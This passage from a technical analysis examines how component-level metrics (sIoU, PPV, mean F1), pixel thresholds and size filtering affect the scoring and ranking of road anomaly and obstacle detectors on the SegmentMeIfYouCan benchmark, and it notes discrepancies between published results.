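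The four percentages imply that for every 1,000 pixels the prediction covers on the larger anomaly, it covers about 317 on the smaller one. The denominator of the smaller anomaly's IoU is then about 1,464 pixels, of which 1,000 belong to its neighbour. Removing those leaves 464, and 317 out of 464 is 68%. The smaller anomaly's IoU was therefore low almost entirely because its neighbour was large. The proportions also imply that at most a tenth of the prediction lies on neither anomaly, so the prediction's PPV is at least 90%.

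A detector can therefore get full credit for two objects without separating them. Chan and colleagues intended this because they prioritized locating anomalous regions over counting the objects in them. If a single blob correctly covers two crates lying side by side, the car has the information it needs to avoid both.

Nekrasov and colleagues hold that individual objects do matter. They added instance labels to these test sets and score detectors by average precision (AP) over instances. Some recent work reports instance AP alongside pixel metrics and omits component metrics. *SAFe* (2026), for example, reports AUPRC and FPR95 on SegmentMeIfYouCan and instance AP on the relabelled data.

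Predictions can also split one object instead of merging several. In another example from Chan and colleagues, two predicted fragments lie on the same anomaly. Here they compute the overlap for each prediction, as Rottmann and colleagues did. The adjustment raises the larger fragment's overlap from 78.97% to 81.69% and the smaller one's from 3.44% to 18.91%. The smaller fragment is still below all eleven thresholds because its denominator includes the anomaly pixels that neither fragment covers.

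### Two rules for false alarms

That low value would make the fragment a false alarm under the rule in the first version of the SegmentMeIfYouCan paper, which used sIoU for both true and predicted components. A later version switched to PPV for predicted components, so the fragment is a false alarm only if too much of it lies outside the anomaly.

Their original results for maximized entropy on RoadObstacle21 suggest how much the old rule mattered. With the same mask, raising τ from 0.25 to 0.75 increases missed obstacles by 111 (from 136 to 247) and false components by 119 (from 202 to 321). Most of the new false components are probably predictions on obstacles that the detector partly covered, so one partly found obstacle produced two errors.

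A horse-drawn carriage shows how the rules differ. In *Segment Me If You Can*, a set of slides about the benchmark, Chan, Lis and colleagues explain that the annotators labelled such a carriage and its horses together as an anomaly. Suppose the carriage and horses form one component, and a detector marks only the horses, which make up 40% of it. At τ = 0.5, the original rule counts a miss and a false alarm. The PPV rule counts only the miss, which seems fairer because the detector did mark something unfamiliar.

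Under either rule, false alarms can lower F1 a great deal even when the number of objects found stays the same. SynBoost, a detector that compares each image with a synthetic reconstruction of it, misses 136 of the 388 obstacles at τ = 0.25 in the original results, as many as maximized entropy. But SynBoost has 388 false components and maximized entropy has 202, so their F1 scores are 49.0% and 59.9%.

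Published mean F1 scores may count false alarms by either PPV or sIoU. Shoeb and colleagues define false alarms by PPV, but the mean F1 scores they list on RoadObstacle21 for maximized entropy (48.51%) and SynBoost (37.57%) match those Chan and colleagues first calculated using sIoU for both missed objects and false alarms. Comparing these scores with those of a new detector evaluated under the PPV rule would favour the new detector, because the sIoU rule tends to count more false alarms.

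The symbol F1* can also cause confusion. Chan and colleagues use it for the highest F1 a detector reaches over *pixels*, while *Mask2Anomaly* uses it for component F1. For maximum softmax on RoadObstacle21, the benchmark paper reports an F1* of 22.5% and *Mask2Anomaly* reports 6.25%. The second figure is the detector's mean component F1, which the benchmark paper gives as 6.3%.

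## How much do component scores depend on the threshold and clean-up?

One score map can yield many different masks, and component scores vary with them. Chan and colleagues therefore built a default procedure into their benchmark:

1. Find δ*, the pixel threshold at which the detector reaches its highest pixel F1 on the test set.
2. Flag every pixel that scores above δ* and group the flagged pixels into components.
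3. Delete predicted components smaller than 500 pixels on the anomaly track, or smaller than 50 pixels on the obstacle track.

Two of these steps rely on the test labels. Computing pixel F1 requires them, and Chan and colleagues chose the size limits by looking at the smallest true components. Research groups may skip the procedure and submit their own masks.

### What δ* rewards

Pixel F1 can be written as

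F1(δ) = 2·TP(δ) / (TP(δ) + FP(δ) + P)

where P is again the number of anomalous pixels. Suppose a slightly lower δ adds a small batch of flagged pixels, and a share p of them is anomalous. For each added pixel, the numerator grows by 2p and the denominator by 1, so F1 rises only if 2p is larger than the current F1. Lowering the threshold therefore pays as long as more than F1/2 of the newly flagged pixels are anomalous.

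Choosing the threshold δ* that maximizes pixel F1 makes the threshold more permissive for weak detectors. On RoadObstacle21, the highest pixel F1 is 79.6% for maximized entropy and 22.5% for maximum softmax. Near δ*, adding a batch of pixels to the detections raises F1 only if at least about 40% of them belong to obstacles for maximized entropy, or about 11% for maximum softmax. Maximum softmax can therefore add up to about eight false pixels for each true one without lowering its F1. If the false pixels are scattered, many of them become separate false components.

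To check whether δ* also suits component scores, Chan and colleagues varied δ for six detectors and recorded the mean F1 over components. Some detectors, including SynBoost on RoadObstacle21, scored highest exactly at δ*. With a better threshold, maximized entropy would have gained 2.8 points on RoadAnomaly21, and maximum softmax 4.1 points on RoadObstacle21. The best threshold for maximum softmax was 0.30 away from δ*, while for every other detector it was within 0.05.

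The threshold matters a lot for maximum softmax, which would rise from 6.9% to 11.0% with its best threshold. It would then pass ODIN, a refinement of the same method that scores 10.0% at δ*, although ODIN might also gain from a better threshold. The choice matters less for maximized entropy, which would rise from 34.5% to 37.3% on RoadAnomaly21, where the next detector scores 12.9%.

### A threshold that needs the answers

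In their survey, Shoeb and colleagues object that nobody could choose δ* this way for a car on the road, because developers rarely have many labelled examples of unfamiliar objects for calibrating the threshold. They also argue that a score at the optimum doesn't show how sensitive a detector is to the threshold. Two detectors can have the same mean F1 at δ* even if one works almost as well over a wide range of thresholds and the other fails after a small change.

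Chan and colleagues defend δ* as a legitimate default because it comes close to the best component score for most detectors, and they encourage research groups to submit better masks. Their study supports the first point but doesn't answer the question raised in the survey, because it compares δ* with the best threshold rather than with one that a developer could find without the test labels. If δ* is nearly optimal, the published component scores are close to the highest that thresholding and size filtering can produce from each score map, and a deployed detector should be expected to do worse.

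Letting groups submit their own masks does not make the comparison fair either. The default procedure uses the test labels to make masks for everyone else, but a group that makes its own can't see those labels. The public validation sets are a poor substitute, with 16 components on the anomaly track and 45 on the obstacle track. Chan and colleagues themselves advise against tuning on these sets because they contain so few road surfaces and obstacle types.

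Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues (2024) try to avoid a pixel threshold by classifying whole segments in *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios*. Their detector, LR, places a grid of points over the image to prompt the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network that cuts the image into segments. LR then compares each segment with 10,000 stored examples of free road and 10,000 of obstacles. It calls the segment an obstacle if its five nearest obstacle examples are, on average, at least as similar to it as its five nearest road examples.

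LR still has a cutoff, a similarity ratio of 1, but it is fixed in advance without using the test labels. Its mean F1 on RoadObstacle21 is 78.4%, slightly above the 77.7% of UNO, the best earlier detector in the comparison. However, small objects can fall between the grid points. If SAM gives an obstacle no segment of its own, LR treats it as road by default, and changing the threshold later cannot recover it. LR misses more than 5% of the obstacles in LostAndFound-NoKnown this way, which is why its FPR95 breaks down on that set.

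*Segment Every Out of Distribution Object* (2024) converts an ordinary anomaly score map into prompts for a segmentation model and takes whole objects from that model's output. The paper reports an average improvement of about 40% in mean F1 over earlier methods across several benchmarks. Component scores therefore partly measure how well a method turns its score map into masks.

### Maximal detection margin

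*Maskomaly* (Ackermann and Sakaridis, 2023) proposed a direct measure of how much a detector depends on its threshold, because a high AUPRC sometimes went with a poor mask. On one test image, maximized entropy had an AUPRC of 95.5% but still gave high scores to large areas that were not anomalous.

Their maximal detection margin (MDM) requires scores between 0 and 1, a quality measure such as F1, and a minimum quality T. It is the length of the longest unbroken interval of thresholds at which the mask's quality stays above T:

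MDM = the largest y − x such that F1(δ) > T for every δ from x to y

If F1 exceeds 60% at all thresholds from 0.2 to 0.7 and at no others, the margin is 0.5, or 50%. Ackermann and Sakaridis found no obvious value for T, so they took 60% and 70% from typical scores on two standard segmentation datasets. They applied the measure to RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 web images, half of which are also in the SegmentMeIfYouCan test data.

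| Detector | AUPRC | MDM at 60% | MDM at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maskomaly | 70.9% | 67.1% | 35.9% |
| Maskomaly, tuned | 80.8% | 62.6% | 20.8% |
| Maximized entropy | 79.7% | 25.2% | 9.2% |
| ObsNet | 54.7% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| SynBoost | 38.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Maximized entropy beats the standard version of Maskomaly by 8.8 points in AUPRC, but its margin at 60% is less than half as wide. A developer who picked a threshold between 0 and 1 at random would have at least a 67% chance of an F1 above 60% with standard Maskomaly, but could count on only a 25% chance with maximized entropy. Tuning Maskomaly to maximize AUPRC on this same set raised its AUPRC by almost ten points but narrowed both margins.

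Maskomaly's wide margin comes from building on Mask2Former, a segmentation network that proposes whole regions and assigns a class to each, so pixels in the same region tend to get similar scores. Among the regions that the network classifies confidently, 93% of the membership values are 0.1 or lower, and 80% of the rest are 0.9 or higher. Only about 1.4% lie in between, so moving the threshold through the middle of the range changes few pixels. The disadvantage is that a small change elsewhere can make an entire region appear or disappear.

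MDM depends on the scale of the scores, a weakness that AUPRC and FPR95 do not share. Suppose a detector's F1 is above 60% for thresholds between 0.04 and 0.25, which gives a margin of 21%. Taking the square root of every score does not change the ranking of the pixels or the masks the detector can produce, but the threshold range becomes 0.2 to 0.5 and the margin rises to 30%. A research group could therefore widen its margin by stretching the useful part of the scale, without improving the detector.

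A zero margin is also ambiguous. SynBoost gets 0% at the 60% level because its F1 does not stay above 60% over any range of thresholds, but a detector with a steady F1 of 59% would also get 0%. Even when the interval is wide on one test set, the same thresholds may not work on another. MDM addresses the hidden fragility criticized in the survey better than a single F1 value does, and Shoeb and colleagues call it a step in the right direction, but computing it also requires labels.

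### What the size filter removes

Chan and colleagues also scored their detectors without the filter in step 3. For the three strongest detectors on the obstacle track, the filter matters far more than the choice of δ did in the threshold study. The table gives the number of false components at τ = 0.5 and the mean F1.

| Test set and detector | False components, filtered | False components, unfiltered | Mean F1, filtered | Mean F1, unfiltered |
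|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle21: maximized entropy | 158 | 758 | 54.2% | 30.3% |
| RoadObstacle21: SynBoost | 363 | 1,432 | 40.4% | 19.2% |
| RoadObstacle21: road inpainting | 586 | 4,789 | 40.2% | 9.3% |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown: road inpainting | 646 | 4,852 | 56.9% | 25.2% |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown: maximized entropy | 598 | 2,813 | 55.0% | 32.7% |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown: SynBoost | 230 | 535 | 53.0% | 47.7% |

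On RoadObstacle21, SynBoost and road inpainting score about the same with the filter, but SynBoost scores twice as high as road inpainting without it. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, removing the filter reverses the order of the three detectors. Road inpainting drops from first to last because its masks contain thousands of tiny false components, while SynBoost's contain few.

These specks barely affect a pixel score. Without the filter, maximized entropy has 600 more false components on RoadObstacle21. Each covers at most 49 pixels, so together they cover at most 29,400 of the roughly 265 million road pixels, or about 0.01%. But they cause all of the fall in F1 at τ = 0.5, from 55.7% to 31.1%, since the number of missed obstacles is 177 with or without the filter.

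The survey criticises the filter for discarding small correct detections, even though finding small objects is one of the main reasons to use segmentation, and for penalising detectors too little when they scatter small false alarms over the road. The figures above support the criticism about false alarms.

The size limits themselves cause the harm to small obstacles. If a detector marks exactly the 18 pixels of the smallest obstacle in RoadObstacle21, the clean-up removes the prediction because it is under 50 pixels. A prediction must cover at least 50 pixels to be kept, which limits the sIoU of an isolated 18-pixel obstacle to 18/50, or 0.36. On the anomaly track, the smallest anomaly has 122 pixels and the limit is 500, so its sIoU can't exceed 0.244 unless the prediction also covers a neighbouring anomaly. With an sIoU that low, it would count as missed at all eleven overlap thresholds,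 however good the detector.

The filter seems to affect few obstacles in RoadObstacle21, since no detector loses more than four of them at τ = 0.5. The loss is greater on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation set, which has 165 components and which Chan and colleagues evaluate as an anomaly-track set, presumably with the 500-pixel limit. ODIN finds 29 anomalies without the filter and 19 with it, and SynBoost finds 68 without it and 58 with it. SynBoost's mean F1 still rises from 13.3% to 38.0% with the filter, because its false components drop from 723 to 62, but this is hard to read as a gain in safety when the detector misses ten more real objects.

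There is a case for some filtering. A driving system that braked for every seven-by-seven-pixel speck would be unusable, so its developers would probably remove specks too. Chan and colleagues recommend the filter to groups without a better clean-up method and disclose that they set its limits using knowledge of the ground truth. A developer would have to choose a limit without that knowledge and weigh the benefit of removing each speck against the chance that it is a distant obstacle.

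The published comparison is less reliable for RoadAnomaly21, because three detectors have more false components with the filter than without it. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far a pixel's features lie from those of the known classes, has 1,478 with the filter and 1,464 without it. Maximum softmax and ODIN show the same pattern. Deleting predictions can't create false ones, so the two masks must differ in some other way. Mean F1 changes by at most 0.3 points for nine of the ten detectors, but this is weak evidence that the filter has little effect, given the problem with the masks. The tenth detector, the ensemble, goes from 1,511 false components with the filter to 1,528,861 without it, or about 15,000 per image.

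### Two sets of scores that disagree

Maximized entropy has a mean F1 of 54.2% on RoadObstacle21 in the final benchmark paper. The survey lists 48.5%, the value from before the false-alarm rule changed from sIoU to PPV. Both report the same average sIoU (47.9%) and average PPV (62.6%), so the mask is probably the same, and the threshold and filter are unlikely to explain the difference in F1. At τ = 0.75, the new rule reduced the number of false components from 321 to 174 and raised F1 from 33.2% to 40.1%.

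The survey's entry thus appears to combine the newer PPV average with an F1 that does not use PPV. *Maskomaly*, by Ackermann and Sakaridis, similarly lists maximized entropy on the anomaly track with the final sIoU and PPV averages but a mean F1 of 28.7%, which is close to the original 29.0% and well below the final 34.5%. The change of rule accounts for the size of the gap. The F1 values may come from the public leaderboard, if its software kept the old rule after the benchmark paper changed, but neither the survey nor *Maskomaly* confirms this.

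*A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects* (Nayal, Shoeb and Güney, 2024) adds a small module, UEM, to an existing segmentation network to estimate whether each pixel looks more like an unfamiliar object or a known class. The paper reports an AUPRC of 94.40% and an FPR95 of 0.10% for the best version of UEM on the obstacle track, but no component scores. Two later papers report very different component scores for UEM.

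| Publication | AUPRC | FPR95 | Average sIoU | Average PPV | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment-level paper, 2024 | 94.40% | 0.10% | 49.8% | 76.8% | 67.2% |
| Survey, 2025 | 94.38% | 0.10% | 57.9% | 41.2% | 43.3% |

A different rule for false alarms can't fully explain the difference, because average sIoU and average PPV do not depend on that rule. In the survey's figures, the mask covers more of the obstacles and contains more false area, as expected from a lower pixel threshold applied to the same score map. Leaving out the size filter would also reduce PPV, but it raised average sIoU by at most three points for the detectors that Chan and colleagues tested on this set, whereas UEM's differs by eight. The survey's row is plausible in itself, since road inpainting has a similar sIoU (57.6%), PPV (39.5%) and mean F1 (40.2%).

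None of the three papers explains the discrepancy, though Shoeb is an author of all of them. It is large enough to change whether UEM scores above or below RbA. RbA's mean F1 is 57.4% in both the segment-level paper and the survey, but UEM is ten points ahead of it in one and fourteen points behind in the other.

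## How does the ranking of methods change between pixel and component scores?

UEM and RbA have nearly the same AUPRC, at 94.4% and 95.1%, but their mean F1 scores differ widely. Such mismatches are common among the best current detectors but were rare in 2021, when methods ranked in almost the same order on pixel and component scores.

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how similar two rankings are. For n methods, let d be the difference between a method's places in the two rankings. Then

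ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))

ρ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite ones, and near 0 for unrelated ones. None of the papers discussed below publishes ρ, so every value was calculated here from their tables.

### The 2021 results

Chan and colleagues tested ten detectors on RoadAnomaly21 and eleven on each of the two obstacle sets. The ρ between AUPRC and mean F1 is 0.96 on RoadAnomaly21, 0.93 on RoadObstacle21 and 0.92 on LostAndFound-NoKnown. Maximized entropy ranks first by both metrics on RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21, and road inpainting ranks first by both on LostAndFound-NoKnown.

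A few detectors still ranked very differently from one score to another. The table gives four of the eleven results on RoadObstacle21, with misses and false components counted at τ = 0.5.

| Detector | AUPRC | FPR95 | Missed obstacles (of 388) | False components | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy | 85.1% | 0.8% | 177 | 158 | 54.2% |
| SynBoost | 70.3% | 3.1% | 185 | 363 | 40.4% |
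| Road inpainting | 52.6% | 47.1% | 131 | 586 | 40.2% |
| Embedding density | 0.8% | 46.4% | 244 | 11,037 | 2.4% |

Road inpainting missed the fewest obstacles of the eleven detectors, although it came third on AUPRC and ninth on FPR95. SynBoost's AUPRC was almost 18 points higher, but it missed 54 more obstacles. It raised fewer false alarms, though, and the two detectors had nearly the same mean F1.

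Embedding density, which flags image features that are improbable given the training scenes, is a more extreme case. It had the lowest AUPRC but missed the fourth-fewest obstacles, because its mask contained thousands of false components. Across the eleven detectors, the rank correlation with AUPRC was 0.93 for a score that combines misses and false alarms, but 0.66 for the number of missed obstacles alone.

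### Twenty-five detectors in 2025

The survey by Shoeb and colleagues lists 25 entries for RoadObstacle21 with both pixel and component scores. Across them, ρ between AUPRC and mean F1 is 0.92, about the same as in 2021. A correlation this high is easy to reach because the entries vary widely in quality. Eight entries have an AUPRC below 40%, and none has a mean F1 above 11.1%. The twelve entries with an AUPRC above 85% all have a mean F1 above 43%.

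A research group choosing a detector would look only at the top of the list, where the order is very different.

| Detector | AUPRC | FPR95 | Average sIoU | Average PPV | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 95.12% | 0.08% | 53.34% | 59.08% | 57.44% |
| UEM | 94.38% | 0.10% | 57.90% | 41.20% | 43.30% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 93.22% | 0.20% | 55.72% | 75.42% | 68.15% |
| UNO | 93.19% | 0.16% | 70.97% | 72.17% | 77.65% |
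| EAM | 92.87% | 0.52% | 65.85% | 76.50% | 75.58% |
| LR | 92.00% | 0.20% | 62.90% | 81.90% | 78.40% |

Among these six detectors, the rank correlation ρ between AUPRC and mean F1 is −0.89. RbA ranks first on AUPRC and fifth on mean F1, while LR ranks last on AUPRC and first on mean F1. Only 12 of the 720 possible orders of six detectors would give a ρ this low or lower. The strong negative correlation does not depend on which published mean F1 is used for UEM, since replacing 43.3% with 67.2% changes ρ to −0.94.

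However, the reversal also depends on stopping at six entries. Adding the seventh, PixOOD, weakens ρ to −0.36, and adding the eighth as well brings it to −0.07. Six is still a natural cutoff, because PixOOD is three points lower on AUPRC.

The discrepancy in RbA's scores matters more, because it accounts for most of the negative correlation. Liu and colleagues list RbA on the same track with an AUPRC of 91.8% and a mean F1 of 60.9%, which moves it from first to last of the six methods on AUPRC. With these values, ρ shrinks to −0.37, or to −0.09 with the higher mean F1 for UEM.

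The spread of the scores is more dependable than the reversal. The six detectors in the table span only 3.1 points on AUPRC but 35.1 points on mean F1, or 21 points with UEM's higher value. At this level of AUPRC, a detector's score gives almost no indication of its mean F1.

The same pattern appears on LostAndFound-NoKnown, but it is weaker. Across the survey's 16 entries, ρ between AUPRC and mean F1 is 0.74. Among the nine entries with the highest AUPRC, ρ is −0.13. Their AUPRC values are within about seven points of each other, while their mean F1 ranges from 30.5% to 72.6%.

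FPR95 is an even poorer guide to mean F1 on LostAndFound-NoKnown. Its correlation ρ with mean F1 (counting a low FPR95 as good) is only 0.25 there, compared with 0.88 on RoadObstacle21. LR and RbA, the two detectors with the highest mean F1 on LostAndFound-NoKnown, rank last and fifth from last on FPR95, with values of 100% and 22.6%. LR's FPR95 is so high because there are a few obstacles it can never recover, but leaving LR out raises ρ only to 0.51.

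### LR: scoring segments instead of pixels

LR is the clearest case of a detector designed to produce good masks rather than to rank pixels well. In the paper that introduced it, Shoeb and colleagues argue that component scores matter more to practitioners because the software that uses a detector's output needs detections, not confidence values.

LR discards SAM segments that are duplicated, of low quality or off the road. For each remaining segment, it takes a vector of 2,048 numbers from inside SAM, at a point after the network has combined the image with the prompt. Shoeb and colleagues chose this point because they consider the prompt essential for finding an object's outline.

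In its general form, LR's comparison with its two stored collections, free road and obstacles, is a likelihood ratio,

LR(x) = p_obstacle(x) / p_free(x)

where x is the segment's vector and each p is a probability density estimated from one collection. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other test misses fewer obstacles at the same rate of false alarms if both densities are correct. Modelling free road alone would be simpler, but a density model fitted to one kind of data sometimes gives even higher values to data of another kind.

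A ratio of 1 is the natural cutoff if road and obstacle segments are equally common. Real obstacles are rare, so this cutoff overestimates how likely they are. Shoeb and colleagues accept this bias for safety, because correcting it would let prior expectations override the visual evidence.

They compared segments with the two collections in three ways: nearest neighbours, a mixture of 50 Gaussians, and normalizing flows, which are neural networks that learn a density. The nearest-neighbour version compares average similarities, so it only approximates a likelihood ratio.

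| Version of LR | AUPRC, RoadObstacle21 | Mean F1, RoadObstacle21 | AUPRC, LostAndFound-NoKnown | Mean F1, LostAndFound-NoKnown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 92.0% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 72.6% |
| Gaussian mixture | 91.9% | 76.9% | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| Normalizing flows | 77.1% | 62.7% | 76.9% | 61.0% |

The normalizing flows separated the two collections best on the training data and did worst on both test sets. AUPRC and mean F1 rank the versions of this one design in the same order, but they don't rank different designs in the same order. In the survey's list for RoadObstacle21, the version with normalizing flows would come fourteenth on AUPRC and fifth on mean F1. Its mean F1 would place it ahead of RbA, even though RbA's AUPRC is 18 points higher.

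The LR paper compares its method with five earlier detectors on LostAndFound-NoKnown, and three of them appear here. NFlowJS is a detector trained on synthetic examples of unfamiliar objects.

| Detector | AUPRC | Average sIoU | Average PPV | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFlowJS | 89.28% | 54.63% | 59.74% | 61.75% |
| PixOOD | 85.07% | 30.18% | 78.47% | 44.41% |
| LR | 83.70% | 49.70% | 95.90% | 72.60% |
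| Road inpainting | 82.93% | 49.21% | 60.67% | 52.25% |

LR and road inpainting are within a point of each other on both AUPRC and average sIoU, but LR's mean F1 is 20 points higher. LR's PPV is also much higher, so its F1 advantage must come mainly from fewer false alarms.

PixOOD ranks first on AUPRC in the survey's list for this set, which omits NFlowJS, but ninth of 16 on mean F1. Its weakness is the opposite of road inpainting's. Most of what PixOOD flags is correct, but its mask covers on average less than a third of an obstacle, as measured by sIoU.

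Part of LR's lead may come from better examples rather than from working with segments. Its stored vectors come from an internal dataset of labelled obstacles, recorded with a test vehicle on city streets and highways, while many competing detectors learned from objects cut out of everyday photographs and pasted into street scenes. Shoeb and colleagues did not train a pixel-based detector on their own data, so the comparison does not separate the two effects.

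### Near-ties at the top

The reversal may arise because the leaders' AUPRC values are too close for their order to mean much. The 3.1 points between RbA and LR correspond to roughly 25,000 of the 0.8 million obstacle pixels in RoadObstacle21, and the largest obstacle has 77,435 pixels. A detector that gave this obstacle lower anomaly scores than the road would lose more than nine points of AUPRC, but at most about half a point of F1 at any τ. A few large obstacles could therefore decide the order of the top six on AUPRC. This is an inference from the obstacle sizes, since the survey does not report scores for individual obstacles.

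The 20-point gap in mean F1 between UNO and RbA must have some cause other than the chance ordering of near-ties in AUPRC. The next six entries in the survey are also close on AUPRC, from 85.1% to 88.9%, but their mean F1 values all lie between 48.5% and 51.0%.

### Coherent masks

The usual explanation for the change in ranking is that some detectors produce whole objects and others produce scattered pixels. Shoeb and colleagues illustrate this with a road scene in which UEM gives the obstacle high scores, but any single threshold either produces fragments and false alarms or misses the obstacle.

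A network that works with whole regions does not solve this by itself. RbA, Mask2Anomaly, UNO and EAM all build on Mask2Former, as Maskomaly does, yet their mean F1 values range from 57% to 78%. How they use the regions may matter more. RbA adds up the scores of all known classes at each pixel and flags pixels where the total is low. It therefore detects an unfamiliar object as the area left over by the known regions, and Shoeb and colleagues argue that such leftovers often fail to form a whole object. UNO reserves one of the network's region proposals for unfamiliar objects and trains it on examples of them.

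This explanation fits the order of the scores, but the detectors also differ in training and network size. The survey allows one cleaner comparison, between RbA with and without training on examples of unfamiliar objects. This training raises AUPRC by 7.3 points and mean F1 by 7.0, so a change that improves the ranking of pixels can improve the mask about as much.

For their survey, Shoeb and colleagues ran some simple detectors on a single network built on DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder. One detector used the highest raw class output as its score, and another used the entropy of the class probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. On RoadObstacle21, both have an AUPRC of 42.73%, but their mean F1 values are 21.9% and 15.0%, respectively. The match to two decimal places is suspicious and may be a copying error, since the same two scores are 23 points apart on AUPRC on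 LostAndFound-NoKnown. If the match is real, it is strong evidence that equally good rankings can yield unequal masks.

Maximized entropy on this network can be compared more reliably with PixOOD, because both take their features from DINOv2. On LostAndFound-NoKnown they have nearly the same AUPRC (85.4% for maximized entropy and 85.1% for PixOOD), but their mean F1 values are 58.8% and 44.4%. Two methods with the same encoder and similar AUPRC can therefore produce masks of different quality. Maximized entropy covers far more of the obstacles, with an average sIoU of 57% against 30%, although PixOOD's average PPV is 25 points higher.

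### Gating pixels by object

OoDDINO comes closest to a direct test, because Liu and colleagues add it to existing detectors and report pixel and component scores before and after. The original detector, either RPL or RbA, stays frozen and produces its usual score map. Grounding DINO, a model that detects objects from text descriptions, runs alongside it. Liu and colleagues retrained Grounding DINO with maps of the segmentation network's uncertainty as extra input. It draws boxes around likely anomalies, and a small network then sets one pixel threshold inside the boxes and another outside. A moderately high score can therefore count as anomalous inside a box and as noise on empty road.

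| Track and base detector | AUPRC | Average sIoU | Average PPV | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly track, RPL | 83.4% → 87.3% | 49.7% → 48.1% | 29.9% → 52.4% | 30.1% → 56.1% |
| Anomaly track, RbA | 90.9% → 85.6% | 55.7% → 46.2% | 52.1% → 55.2% | 46.8% → 54.9% |
| Obstacle track, RPL | 85.9% → 94.1% | 52.6% → 67.7% | 56.6% → 81.3% | 56.6% → 86.5% |
| Obstacle track, RbA | 91.8% → 94.5% | 58.4% → 73.0% | 58.8% → 80.4% | 60.9% → 89.9% |

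On the anomaly track, adding OoDDINO to RbA lowers AUPRC by 5.3 points but raises mean F1 by 8.1. The new mask covers less of the anomalies on average, so the higher mean F1 probably comes from fewer false components. On the obstacle track, adding OoDDINO raises AUPRC by only 2.7 points and mean F1 by 29.

Part of the gain could come from the scoring rule. Liu and colleagues define false alarms by PPV, but their value for maximized entropy, 48.5%, follows the older rule based on sIoU. If they scored OoDDINO by the newer rule and copied the other rows, OoDDINO would have an unfair advantage. Switching to the newer rule raises maximized entropy's score by nearly six points on either track. A difference of that size could account for most of RbA's gain on the anomaly track, but not for gains of 29 or 30 points on the obstacle track.

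The results also show that a detector can score well at both the pixel and component levels. The two OoDDINO versions each combine an AUPRC above 94% with a mean F1 above 86%, so adding them to the survey's top six would weaken ρ from −0.89 to −0.19.

We don't know which part of OoDDINO improves the masks, because Liu and colleagues tested the parts separately on RPL but reported only the pixel-level metrics AUPRC and FPR95. On the obstacle track, labeling everything outside Grounding DINO's boxes as normal cut AUPRC from 96.9% to 77.1%. Adding the two thresholds raised it to 97.1%, and the complete system reached 97.7%. RPL's starting values in this test match the validation-set values in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, so the test probably used only 30 images for this track.

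### A good ranking with a bad mask

A detector can also rank pixels well but have an unsuitable threshold. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* scores 13 detectors on video frames from LostAndFound. Across them, ρ between AUPRC and the paper's component F1 is −0.15. RbA has an AUPRC of 43.0% but a component F1 of 7.5%, while EAM has the highest component F1, 46.7%, with an AUPRC of 7.3%.

The paper's results on SOS, another set of German road videos, are even more puzzling. RbA has the best AUPRC (86.2%) and the best FPR95 of the nine detectors that work on single images, but its component F1 is 7.5%, second from last. An AUPRC this high guarantees that a much better mask exists, at least by pixel F1, which must reach about 71% at some threshold. If pixel F1 never exceeded f, precision at recall r could be no higher than f·r / (2r − f), or 1 where this formula gives more. For f = 0.71, the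 area under that limit is 0.86, slightly below RbA's AUPRC.

The mask behind the published component scores was probably much worse than that. Its average sIoU and PPV are 8.2% and 9.3%, whereas RbA reaches more than 50% on both in the survey's results for RoadObstacle21. RbA's scores are sums over classes rather than probabilities, so a cutoff that suits other detectors could easily fail on them. The paper does not test this explanation, and a mask with good pixel F1 could still contain many small false positives.

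### What recent papers report

*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports pixel and component scores on both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks. Its detector, VL-Anomaly, extends Mask2Anomaly with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. It trains the segmentation network's features to agree with CLIP's descriptions of the known classes, so that an odd-looking tree or patch of sky is still recognisable as tree or sky. The final anomaly score depends on how well a pixel fits the known class it matches best, with a weight of 0.7 on the network's own confidence and 0.3 on two comparisons with text.

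| Track and detector | AUPRC | FPR95 | Average sIoU | Average PPV | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly track, Mask2Anomaly | 88.7% | 14.6% | 60.4% | 45.7% | 48.6% |
| Anomaly track, VL-Anomaly | 95.1% | 3.5% | 59.6% | 50.1% | 48.7% |
| Obstacle track, Mask2Anomaly | 93.3% | 0.2% | 61.4% | 70.3% | 69.8% |
| Obstacle track, VL-Anomaly | 91.0% | 0.6% | 61.2% | 73.4% | 70.1% |

On the anomaly track, AUPRC rises by 6.4 points and FPR95 falls by three quarters, but mean F1 barely changes. On the obstacle track, both pixel scores get worse, while mean F1 rises slightly. This may be because FPR95 depends on a low threshold, whereas the component scores depend on a mask made at a higher one. Lowering the scores of background pixels that fall between the two thresholds would improve FPR95 without changing that mask.

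He and colleagues say they reproduced the Mask2Anomaly baseline themselves, but its pixel scores are within 0.1 points of the published ones, while its component scores are not. The published mean F1 values are 47.1% and 68.1%, so the two runs of Mask2Anomaly differ by more than VL-Anomaly's gain over it. It is safest to conclude that VL-Anomaly changed the pixel scores on the anomaly track a great deal and the component scores hardly at all.

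Other recent papers give only pixel scores for the benchmark. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (Reichard, Brasch and colleagues, 2025) introduces Clipomaly, which uses CLIP to find unfamiliar objects and then name them. Component scores would suit Clipomaly well because it produces a mask directly, without a tuned threshold, but the paper gives only AUPRC and FPR95 for the public anomaly track. Clipomaly's AUPRC is 92.2%, which the paper ranks sixth among detectors trained without examples of anomalies.

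Maskomaly is fifth in the same table, with an AUPRC of 93.6%, and ContMAV is seventh with 90.2%. But ContMAV has the higher mean F1, with 63.6% according to *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity*, compared with 49.9% for Maskomaly in the table by He and colleagues.

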